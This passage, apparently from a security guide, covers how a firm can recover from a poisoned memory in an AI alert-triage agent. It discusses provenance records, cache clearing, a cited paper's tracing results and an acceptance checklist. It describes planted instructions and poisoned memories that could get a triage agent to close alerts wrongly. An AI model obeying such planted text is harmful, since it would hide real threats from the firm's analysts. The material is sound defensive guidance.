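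Restoring the visible records may not be enough if the firm runs its own model. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the server's key-value cache kept computations from steps that the software had undone. This changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache corrected all 25. Staff should end open sessions and clear their caches before re-running cases.

The list in step 3 limits how many cases the firm has to re-run. If 14 cases used the entry directly and five more used memories derived from it, re-running all 19 on Opus 5.5 costs about $7. Without the list, the firm would have to re-run all 32,000 alerts since 26 November, which would cost about $12,000, not counting analysts' time to check any changed verdicts.

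Those links must exist before the attack. Shah and Kathrotia's November 2026 paper specifies what the software should record whenever text or a decision moves between the agent, its memory and outside systems. For the firm, the main records are:

| Record | What it lets staff do |
|---|---|
| Source, trust label and fingerprint of each text the agent read | Find where the planted text entered |
| Links from each memory to its sources and to the entries it replaced | Find copies and restore old entries |
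| The texts in the context window for each verdict | List the affected cases |
| Each action, its values, its approval and how often that approval was used | Find actions that nobody authorised |
| Matching snapshots of memory, transcripts and outside systems, with cache identifiers | Restore them to the same moment |

Each record also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so the firm can detect later edits or deletions. The records belong in a store the agent cannot change. The firm must keep the transcript a memory came from for as long as it keeps the memory, or the links to the transcript will stop working.

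Shah and Kathrotia tested their recording software on 240 simulated runs, half of them with deliberate faults. With full records, the software identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. The figure was 16.7% with only a log of tool calls, and 48.3% with full records that lacked the links between texts. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the software, so real attacks will probably be harder to trace.

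The records averaged 524 bytes each and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. At 25 records per alert, the firm would store about 26 megabytes of records a day, plus the full texts. The full texts still contain the planted instructions, so an agent that helps with the recovery needs the same protections as the triage agent.

### Acceptance checklist

Before the agent may close alerts without review, the firm should confirm that:

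1. Test strings planted in every field that outsiders can fill reach the agent only as placeholders, or reach only a model without tools.
2. With the change ticket withdrawn, no log entry, comment, email or memory can get the 03:10 alert closed.
3. Every memory that could justify a closure names its source record, the analyst who approved it and an expiry date.
4. The agent's account cannot edit tickets, the inventory, detection rules or audit records.
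5. Testers who know the defences have had time to revise their failed attacks.
6. With all defences on, the agent still closes enough harmless alerts to justify its cost.
7. Reviewers see the source records and catch an agreed share of the false closures added to their queue.
8. In a drill with a harmless planted memory, staff can list every case that used it, restore the store and re-run those cases within a day.
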